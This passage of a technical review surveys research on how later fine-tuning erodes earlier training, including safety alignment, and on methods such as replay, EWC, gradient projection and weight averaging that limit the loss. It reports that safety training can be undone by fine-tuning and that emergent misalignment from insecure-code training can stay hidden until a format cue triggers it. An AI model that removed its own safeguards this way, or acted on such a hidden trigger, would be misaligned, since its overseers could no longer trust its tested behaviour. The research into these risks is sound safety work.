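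A model with two weights, x and y, shows how training on a new task can damage safety even when the first step leaves it unchanged. Both weights start at zero. The safety loss is 50y², which depends only on y, and the new task's loss is −x + 0.1xy. At the start, the new task's gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. But as x grows, the gradient for y becomes 0.1x, and training pushes y below zero. After a training time t, x is about t and y is about −0.05t². The safety loss is therefore about 0.125t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. It is 0.008 when t is 0.5, 0.125 when t is 1, and 2 when t is 2.

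Springer, Lee and colleagues prove that safety loss grows at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold. Safety must be sensitive mainly to weight changes in a few directions, the gradient from the new training must start almost at right angles to those directions, and curvature must then turn the gradient towards them. This damage would look sudden to a developer even though it grows smoothly.

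Their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B support only part of this account. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. With full fine-tuning, the datasets that made the models most harmful generally moved the weights further in those directions, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. Even a large movement in sensitive directions does not show that the path bent, since the gradient could have pointed that way from the start. Measuring the bend directly would have taken too much computation.

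### Resistance and rebound

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a fine-tuned model to a stretched spring. It calls a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour "resistance", and a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour "rebound".

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in a single pass and saved a copy after each third of the data. Each copy then answered new prompts. They trained earlier copies forwards, on later copies' answers, and later copies backwards, on earlier copies' answers. The loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets, and averaged 0.212 against 0.238 for forward training. Ji and colleagues conclude that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. But loss also depends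 on how predictable the target answers are, so the backward loss may be lower just because the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

In a test of rebound, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, such as positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind began the second stage with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The higher starting scores could explain why they fell faster, but not why they ended lower.

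The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama versions that were pretrained for longer. The TinyLlama result fits the earlier finding that extra pretraining made OLMo-1B easier to damage.

### Dataset size as stiffness

Ji and colleagues explain rebound with an argument about data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. If a model of limited size has to compress several datasets at once, it does best overall by favouring the largest.

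Their theorem involves a very large dataset, such as pretraining text, a much smaller one, such as safety examples, and a new one that is smaller still. As the new dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing the other two. The effect is larger for the safety examples, by a factor of roughly the ratio between the two datasets' sizes. In the spring analogy, the smaller dataset is the softer spring, so it stretches more. If there were a thousand times as much pretraining text as safety text, new data that added 0.001 bits per token to the compressed pretraining text would add about 1 bit per token to the safety text, halving the probability the model assigns to a typical safety token.

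This theorem doesn't account for training order, because it describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, each weighted in proportion to its size. Under the theorem, the newest and smallest dataset should have the least influence, yet in sequential training it often has the most. The theorem may help explain why a small dataset's effects are fragile, but it cannot explain why the most recent training has so much influence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

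### Driving and rebound forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound from Ren and Sutherland's formula for a single training step. They track S, the probability that a model gives the desired kind of answer, such as a safe one. In the simplest case, where an answer is one token and training on one token does not affect the others' scores, a step of SFT has this effect:

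change in S ≈ η × S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force is positive if the training data resemble the model's desired answers more than its undesired ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers:

rebound force = −S × C₁ + (1 − S) × C₂

C₁ measures how concentrated the desired answers are, and C₂ does the same for the undesired ones. Each is 1 if the model always gives the same answer of that kind, and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. Suppose S is 0.9 and C₂ is 0.1. If the model always refuses harmful requests with the same sentence, C₁ is 1 and the rebound force is −0.89. If it chooses evenly among ten refusals, C₁ is 0.1 and the force is −0.08.

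Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe replies, ranging from a single fixed sentence to replies in ten different styles. Starting from the same level of safety, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B lost it faster if they had been trained on more uniform replies, even when the later data were ordinary instructions.

The force works in both directions. Models with emergent misalignment also returned quickly to their baseline when trained on benign answers. But if both kinds of answer are equally concentrated, the rebound force in the formula disappears at S = 0.5, whatever S was before fine-tuning, so the formula does not describe a pull towards the pretrained model itself.

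The same researchers ran a relearning test similar to the one proposed above for a value stance. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until S was back at its baseline, and then repeated the first stage. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned. This held for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews.

A trace of the first stage remained even after behaviour had returned to its baseline. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the first stage's safe answers had an average log-probability per token of −1.04 after 1,024 steps of safety training and the later reversal, compared with −1.38 in the original model. A pull towards the pretrained model alone would not produce this difference. But some of the trace may be wording rather than safety, since the first and third stages used the same answers.

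### When values form

Later training changes a model's value only if the training examples carry some signal about it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through SFT and then preference training. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

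Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set the models' stances, often very early. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Training it instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, although both datasets are used mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

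DPO on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, then changed little. On the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues give figures, no stance's probability moved by more than 0.13. The chosen and rejected answers in such datasets differ mostly in style, so they provide little training signal for changing a stance.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2026. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only pretraining and SFT performed much like the released versions on safety tests. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other models.

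In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that pretraining already produces distinct internal representations of moral concerns such as care, fairness and authority, and that later training alters some of them.

### An easier path to a prior stance?

Ji and colleagues' findings on resistance and rebound concern a model's return to an earlier state, so they do not support Tamuly's disputed claim that a model with a universalist leaning learns universalism more easily. Making a universalist model more universalist also moves it away from where it started. Their theory therefore gives an advantage to training that restores the original margin, not training that goes beyond it.

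Bhatia and colleagues tested the effect of a prior stance more directly. They had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then used DPO on these pairs to reward support in one version and opposition in the other. On immigration, Llama 3 3B already leaned towards support. Rewarding support strengthened that stance, while rewarding opposition moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Their two figures, 0.53 and 0.46, are close, and it is unclear whether they are changes in probability or final levels.

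They suggest that DPO's training signal is stronger when the model already finds the chosen answer likely. However, DPO's first step is the same size whichever of the two answers it rewards.

Another possible explanation is that equal shifts in a margin can have unequal effects on what a model writes. Suppose a model has only two stances, and training raises the margin of the rewarded one by 2. If the margin starts at 0, that stance goes from 50% of answers to 88%. If it starts at −4, the stance goes from 2% to only 12%. A prior stance could therefore look harder to overturn in written answers even if the margin moves just as easily in both directions. Tamuly measured only margins, so this would not explain a difference in those results. An experiment that trains one domain in both directions should record margins and written answers.

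## Does the training method change how much is lost?

In most direct comparisons, models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning keep more of their earlier abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even when both reach the same score on the new task. But gentler SFT can close much of the gap. Few of these comparisons involved a new objective that conflicted with an old one.

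### Comparing at equal performance

Comparing methods only by how much they forget favours whichever learned less of the new task. To account for this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B with different settings in *RL's Razor*, some with SFT and some with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt, making those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. For each method, the researchers plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on six tests of existing abilities, then compared the best trade-offs between the two.

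Training with GRPO on mathematics, science questions or tool use hardly changed scores on older tasks, whereas SFT lowered them as the score on the new task rose, most sharply for mathematics. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same difference when tested on opening and closing drawers.

The reliability of a comparison between training methods depends on the settings it includes. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with two SFT settings. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on tests of earlier abilities. Choosing between the runs by tool-use score alone would have favored the one that lost more of those abilities.

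### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and his co-authors looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P is the starting model and Q the trained one, then for a given prompt:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(answer) × log(P(answer) / Q(answer))

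The sum covers every possible answer. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and large if Q rarely gives answers that P often gave.

Suppose a network sees a picture of a 4 and must name any even digit. The table shows two ways to train it to be right 90% of the time.

| Label | Correct? | Starting model | Trained model 1 | Trained model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
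| 0 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 7 | No | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL from the starting model | | 0 | 0.31 | 1.10 |

The first trained model still gives "4" twice the probability of "0", as the starting model did. No other model with 90% accuracy in this example has a lower KL divergence from the starting model. The second trained model has learned to label even digits "0", and its KL divergence is more than three times as large.

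In a toy experiment, *RL's Razor* trained a small network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One version of SFT trained it to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Reinforcement learning rewarded any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd digit, and the network forgot more slowly than with that version of SFT.

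Reinforcement learning and two versions of SFT fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence. That curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

The researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting probabilities, then trained it on those labels with SFT. This network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, so the answers a model learns to give seem to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

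On-policy training tends to produce a model close to the starting one because the model learns from its own answers. If it trains only on its correct answers, it moves towards its starting probabilities with the wrong answers removed, like the first trained model in the table. SFT moves it towards whatever answers the dataset contains. The paper proves that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest correct model, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof also uses KL divergence with P and Q swapped, a version that predicted forgetting slightly less well in the toy experiment (93%).

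GRPO also differs from SFT in that it makes wrong answers less likely. To separate this effect from that of on-policy training, the researchers trained models on science questions with two more methods. One was on-policy but used only correct answers, and it behaved like GRPO. The other, SimPO, used fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and it behaved like SFT.

SimPO is closely related to DPO, so DPO on fixed pairs may also cause about as much forgetting as SFT. DPO's squeezing effect, which can make both answers in a pair less probable, is another reason not to assume that DPO keeps a model close to its starting point. But the evidence on the method Tamuly used is indirect, because SimPO has no reference model and the paper did not test DPO itself.

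### On-policy data or gentle settings?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attribute this more to on-policy data than to KL divergence. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement. The SFT answers came from a larger Llama model.

| New task | Gain from SFT | Loss on other tasks after SFT | Gain from GRPO | Loss on other tasks after GRPO |
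|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

On the last two tasks, the model learned more with GRPO than with SFT and still showed no forgetting, so the amount learned cannot explain the difference in forgetting between the two methods.

Chen and colleagues then removed GRPO's penalty on KL divergence, which made little difference to forgetting except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They also tested REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare each answer with the rest of its group, and it too caused little forgetting. This counts against *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), which, according to Chen and colleagues, attributes the reduced forgetting to that comparison.

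SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. Regenerating the answers this way may therefore be an alternative to full reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting in these experiments was only 0.52, partly because it pooled different tasks. KL divergences for the arithmetic puzzles were often more than ten times those for general knowledge. Comparing two methods on the same task is a fairer test, but even then the method with the smaller KL divergence did not always forget less. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own answers produced a smaller KL divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 against 48), but a larger loss on other tasks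 (34.6 points against 28.9).

Other evidence against the KL account is weaker. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. The reinforcement learning model also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model had used for the task, compared with 52% for the SFT model. But the researchers measured KL divergence on the old tasks, not the new one, and applied reinforcement learning to the SFT model instead of the original. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two runs that drifted almost exactly the same distance but kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. However, the experiment was small and used a different measure of distance.

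*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* is the main challenge to the on-policy explanation. Joshi, Srebro and Malach repeated the general-knowledge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found SFT settings that matched GRPO's score with essentially no loss on other tasks. They also trained a model on science and then on tool use, and compared SFT with self-distillation in the second stage. Self-distillation is an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer corrects the model's own attempts. Gentler SFT preserved the science score about as well. Self-distillation worked over a wider range of settings, but it too could cause severe forgetting if they chose settings only by the score on the new task.

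Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate and found that the model learned too little, even after ten passes through the data. However, they did not reduce the batch size. Smaller batches give a model more steps per pass, which could make up for the smaller steps that come with a lower learning rate.

Forgetting may depend largely on how far a model moves from its starting behaviour, which would explain these results. On-policy training limits that distance automatically, and careful SFT can limit it too. The source of the SFT answers also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own answers were presumably more like those of Qwen3-32B.

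### Confident conflicts

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage from SFT to particular tokens. The paper calls a training token a "confident conflict" if the model gives it a low probability and gives a different token a very high one. For example, a training answer might call something a "truncated icosahedron" where the model gives "ball" a very high probability as the next word.

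Low probability alone does not identify these tokens, because the model may simply be unsure. To tell the cases apart, Diao and colleagues use entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. They multiply each token's SFT loss by a weight:

weight = entropy of the 20 most probable tokens / log 20

Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.05, which gives an ordinary loss of 3.0. If 19 other tokens have the same probability, the weight is 1 and the loss stays at 3.0. If one other token has the remaining 0.95, the weight is 0.07 and the loss falls to 0.2.

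The table shows results after training on mathematics, averaged over three runs. The general scores measure knowledge, instruction following and the ability to work out what Chinese pronouns refer to.

| Model | Maths before | Maths after SFT | Maths after weighted SFT | General change after SFT | General change after weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
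| GLM4 9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | −6.0 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | −3.2 | −1.1 |

The 32B result is the most convincing, because that model learned a lot and kept most of its general ability. Qwen3 4B gained only about a point in mathematics with either method. In a separate test on tool use, weighting reduced the loss of general ability from 6.3 points to 3.6, but the model gained only 0.3 points on the task instead of 0.9.

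Diao and colleagues also tried ignoring conflicting tokens. Ignoring those in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated forgetting. But ignoring the 15% with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, reduced Qwen3 4B's maths score to 65.6, below its starting score. Learning the task therefore required some of the tokens the model was most confident about.

They argue that confident conflicts do damage by producing very large gradients. In the example above, however, the training signal on the token scores is only about 40% larger for the confident model than for the unsure one. The rest of the damage may come from how strongly these tokens affect other answers, which the experiments did not measure.

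The weighting works against training meant to override a confident answer. Diao and colleagues say that the method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts or teaching a model that the sky is green. In a conflict over values, a relativist answer probably contradicts a universalist model's predictions only at the few words that reveal the stance. The method would give those words almost no weight, so the model could misleadingly pick up the style of relativist answers without the stance.

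### Robots that learn one task after another

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, tested sequential training on robot-control models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated tasks one at a time with GRPO and LoRA, without any method for preventing forgetting. On three sets of tasks, average forgetting was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points. Success on tasks the model never trained on rose by 3 to 6 points.

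They then changed one part of the training method at a time. They measured forgetting as the drop in the model's success on each task from its level just after training on that task.

| Version | Success before training | Success at the end | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 57% | 81% | 0.3 points |
| SFT instead of reinforcement learning | 57% | 30% | 78.7 points |
| Network with 12 million parameters | 67% | 13% | 11.4 points |
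| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 57% | 7% | 40.9 points |

Hu and colleagues conclude that on-policy training, a large pretrained model and LoRA are all necessary. The SFT result is clear, since the model must have learned the tasks well to lose so much afterwards. The small network's result is harder to interpret. It lost 54 points overall but forgot only 11, so it probably did badly even right after training on each task, and part of its loss was a failure to learn.

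The large model had less overlap with the new tasks. Hu and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how sharply the pretraining loss curves along the new task's gradient. The average was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and deletion

In the robot experiments, LoRA with a rank of 512 caused only 0.6 points of forgetting, even though its weight changes had an average effective rank of 303, close to the 325 of full fine-tuning. This suggests that LoRA reduces forgetting for some reason other than low rank, which limits the directions in which the weights can change. Hu and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning causes more forgetting because it changes some layers much more than others. A simpler possibility is that its changes are larger overall, about ten times as large by one measure of total size.

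LoRA did not prevent forgetting in an experiment from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces Deletion Tuning, which teaches a model only by setting some of its weights to zero. Training adjusts a score for each weight in the gate projection, a table of weights in each layer that controls how strongly signals pass through the layer. The model multiplies each of these weights by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its score. The numbers move closer to 0 or 1 during training, and by the end each weight is either deleted or back at its exact original value.

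Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, and tested them on six older benchmarks. Deletion Tuning removed less than 0.05% of the weights and kept the average score on those benchmarks within one point of its starting level. Full fine-tuning lowered the average by 1.3 to 3.1 points. LoRA and a method that trains a random selection of weights lowered it by up to 5.4 points.

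At 8 billion parameters, Deletion Tuning and full fine-tuning performed about equally well on the new task, scoring 83.6% and 83.2%. At 1 billion, Deletion Tuning scored only 54.4%, compared with 60.5% for full fine-tuning, so some of its retention at that size may come from learning less of the new task.

Distance from the starting model fits the result better than the small number of changed weights does. KL divergence stayed at or below 0.05 with Deletion Tuning but reached 0.4 to 1.5 with the other methods. Training a random 0.05% of the weights still caused forgetting, so changing few weights is not enough to prevent it. But KL divergence does not correctly rank the other methods by how much they forget. The run that lost 5.4 points had a KL divergence of at most 1.3, while full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 1.5 and lost no more than 3.1 points. Lu and colleagues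 have not yet tried Deletion Tuning on a sequence of tasks.

### When the objectives are opposed

Nearly all these experiments taught skills that did not contradict what the model had learned before. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested something closer to a conflict. After GRPO training that rewarded helpfulness, models wrote much longer answers, including more detailed answers to harmful requests. On-policy training can therefore weaken an earlier objective if the new reward favours behaviour that the old one discouraged.

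There is also less reason to expect on-policy training to help when the old and new objectives require different answers to the same prompt. The KL account relies on a task having many correct answers, some of them close to what the model already does. If a model gives the old answer 99% of the time and must be trained to give it 1% of the time, the KL divergence on that prompt will be at least 4.5, whatever the training method. If the model starts out giving the old answer 50% of the time, the minimum is 1.6. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the target was far from the model's starting behaviour.

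A model trained on-policy also learns only from answers it writes itself. In Tamuly's experiment, the universalist answers were so much more probable that the model would almost never have written the relativist ones. Reinforcement learning could still have rewarded milder relativist answers if the model sometimes produced them. DPO doesn't need the model to write either answer, because the dataset supplies both.

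KL divergence could also miss the changes that Tamuly measured, because it gives little weight to answers that the starting model rarely produces. If the two prepared answers were the only possible ones, moving the margin from −35 to −33 would leave the KL divergence at almost exactly zero. A low KL divergence after training on values is therefore weak evidence that the model's other preferences have stayed the same.

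## What can hold an earlier objective in place against a later one?

No method can preserve a model's answer to a prompt while training it to prefer the opposite answer to the same prompt. When the prompts differ, some settings of the weights may satisfy both objectives, and replay, penalties on weight changes and gradient projection can all steer training towards them. Adding a context cue can make a same-prompt conflict solvable because the prompts then differ, but the trained behaviour often appears without the cue too.

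### One weight, then two

Take a model with a single weight θ that is also its output for every prompt. Objective A has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is zero at θ = 1. Objective B has the loss ½(θ + 1)², which is zero at θ = −1. Training on A and then on B ends at −1. To protect A, a developer can multiply its loss by a constant λ and add it to B's loss during the second stage. The total is lowest at:

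θ = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1)

| Weight λ on objective A | Final θ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.8 |

A larger λ moves the result closer to A's target but necessarily further from B's, and protecting A completely would prevent the model from learning any of B.

Adding a cue c, which is 0 in A's prompts and 1 in B's, and a second weight φ makes the output θ + φc. With θ = 1 and φ = −2, the output is 1 for A and −1 for B, so both losses are zero. Ordinary sequential training doesn't find this solution. Training on A leads to (θ, φ) = (1, 0). Training on B then lowers both weights equally and stops at (0, −1), where the output for A is 0. The table shows where each kind of protection would lead instead.

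| Protection while training on B | θ | φ | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Replay | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient projection | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Averaging the weights from before and after | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

### Replay

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into later training. The total loss is the loss on the new examples plus λ times the loss on the old ones, so both affect each training step. Replay suits unrelated tasks and cross-domain conflicts, where one model can do well on all the examples. The developer also doesn't need to work out which weights the old task depends on.

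The MSSR method from Lu and colleagues concentrates replay on the examples a model is most likely to forget. It gives each old example a memory strength that decays over time, and decays faster if the model's loss on that example is high. Replaying an example resets its strength to 1, and examples with lower strength are replayed more often. As training continues, the gaps between replay sessions grow and the share of old data shrinks.

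Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 11 tasks in a row. The table gives its final scores (in per cent) on the first six tasks with no replay, with replay at fixed intervals and with MSSR.

| Early task | No replay | Fixed replay | MSSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 62.2 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 70.6 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 92.6 | 95.1 | 97.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 87.8 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
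| Science questions (ARC) | 38.5 | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| School mathematics | 54.0 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| Average | 67.6 | 74.3 | 78.7 |

Fixed replay raised the average by 6.7 points, and MSSR added another 4.4, about half of it from ARC. MSSR took only 5% longer to run than fixed replay. But replay can lower scores on newer tasks. On the easiest set of competition problems, the seventh task, the model scored 87.3% without replay, 84.1% with fixed replay and 86.4% with MSSR.

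Storing more old examples helped, but most of the benefit came from the first 2,000 or so. The paper's two sets of figures for this differ by up to 7 points, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

Mixing can also hide a behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chats. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 25.0% were misaligned, and 22.3% still were when insecure code made up only a fifth of the mixture. The two datasets differed in format, and the model had apparently learned to treat format as a cue. A developer who relies on replay should therefore test the old behaviour on prompts that resemble the new data.

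### Elastic weight consolidation

If the old data are no longer available, a developer can penalise changes to the weights. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which works like a set of springs that pull weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs for more important weights. Ramasesh and colleagues write the loss as:

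L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

- L_B is the loss on the new task.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of the old task.
- Fᵢ is the importance of that weight to the old task.
- λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each weight. To estimate it, Ramasesh and colleagues squared the gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight and averaged the squares over old examples. For their image classifiers, 200 examples were enough.

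In the two-weight model, the cue is 0 in all of A's prompts, so changing φ has no effect on A and φ's importance is zero. EWC therefore holds θ at 1 and lets φ fall to −2. With only one weight, EWC's penalty has the same form as A's loss and gives the same compromise as replay.

EWC scores each weight separately, so it can penalize changes that would be harmless in combination. Suppose the cue is 1 for A and −1 for B, and training on A ends at (0.5, 0.5). Ordinary training on B then lowers θ by 0.5 and raises φ by 0.5. These changes cancel out in the output for A, so both objectives are satisfied without interference. EWC gives both weights high importance and penalizes both changes. With λ = 1, the output for B stops at −0.67 instead of reaching −1.

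*Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that EWC was originally derived for only two tasks, and that a later critic questioned its use with more. In *Soup to Go*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to label even digits and then odd ones. A plain penalty that treated every weight as equally important gave a better trade-off between the two tasks than EWC did. They also point out that such penalties need memory for extra copies of the weights at every step, which is a lot for a large model.

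### Gradient projection

Projection removes the part of each new gradient that would affect the old objective. The developer first computes gradients on some reference data and finds perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁, u₂ and so on, that span them. If g is the new gradient, training uses:

g′ = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ

The gradient left after projection is perpendicular to every reference gradient, so a small step along it leaves the reference losses almost unchanged. In the two-weight model, the output for A depends only on θ. Projecting out the θ direction from B's gradient leaves only the part that changes φ, which is enough to satisfy B. In the one-weight model, the projection would remove the whole gradient, so the model could not learn B.

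Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used projection to protect general abilities during safety training. They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. The projection used one gradient from helpfulness data and one from truthfulness data, both recomputed every few steps. The replay version instead mixed in 10,000 general examples. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

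| Model | Version | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | Robustness to altered text | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No protection | 95.5 | 51.9 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Replay | 73.2 | 56.9 | 74.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
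| Llama 3.1 8B | No protection | 99.9 | 43.3 | 34.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Replay | 75.7 | 59.2 | 44.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 70.0 |

Projection preserved most of the models' ability to follow instructions and reduced safety little or not at all on this test. Replay preserved general abilities about as well but weakened the safety training considerably. In a comparison of SFT runs, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, replay took 4 hours 5 minutes, and unprotected training took 1 hour 49 minutes.

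The headline result is less convincing. Sun and colleagues report that projection raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. These figures average the percentage change in ten test scores, so a tiny change in a very low score can shift the average a lot. About six-sevenths of Qwen's improvement comes from SimpleQA, a hard test of factual questions, where the model got 0.5% right without projection and 3.0% with it. For Llama, the average over the other nine tests was slightly worse with projection than without. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

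Projection protects only what the reference data cover. In Qwen's DPO runs, the SimpleQA score was 3.2% when the reference gradient came from truthfulness data but 1.9% when it came from helpfulness data. The directions also become outdated as the weights change. When they were computed once and never updated, the score was 1.5%, no better than without projection. The gradient of an old objective's loss can also be close to zero once the model has learned that objective, which leaves little to project against. Using gradients of the model's outputs or margins would avoid this.

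*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts weight changes during safety training with reinforcement learning. It records the inputs that a layer receives when the model processes general text, and allows only changes that keep the layer's outputs for those inputs the same, even after a large step. If a layer only ever received (1, 0) from general text, for example, training could freely change the weights that multiply the second number, since that number is always 0. The constraint doesn't protect the model's behavior on text unlike the recorded sample, and it prevents the model from learning a new answer to a recorded prompt.

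### Weight averaging

Weight averaging combines a model's weights from before and after new training. In *Soup to Go*, Kleiman and colleagues average at regular intervals during training instead of only once at the end. Each time, they replace the current weights with the midpoint between them and the old model's weights.

This is closely related to a penalty that treats all weights as equally important. With step size η and penalty strength λ, one step on the penalised loss gives:

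new weights = (1 − ηλ) × current weights + ηλ × old weights − η × gradient

Taking an ordinary step and then averaging, with a share β for the old model, gives an equation of the same form. The two equations match exactly if β = ηλ and the ordinary step is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ). Kleiman and colleagues average only a few times per task, so the match is approximate.

The models in the table were fine-tuned on mathematics and then on three legal tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers. In the "averaged four times" rows, the four averages were spread over the legal training.

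| Model | Version | Maths | Case holdings | Unfair contract terms | Overruled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Maths only | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 7B | Then law, no protection | 0 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 7B | Averaged once at the end | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | Averaged four times | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10% replay | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
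| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Maths only | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
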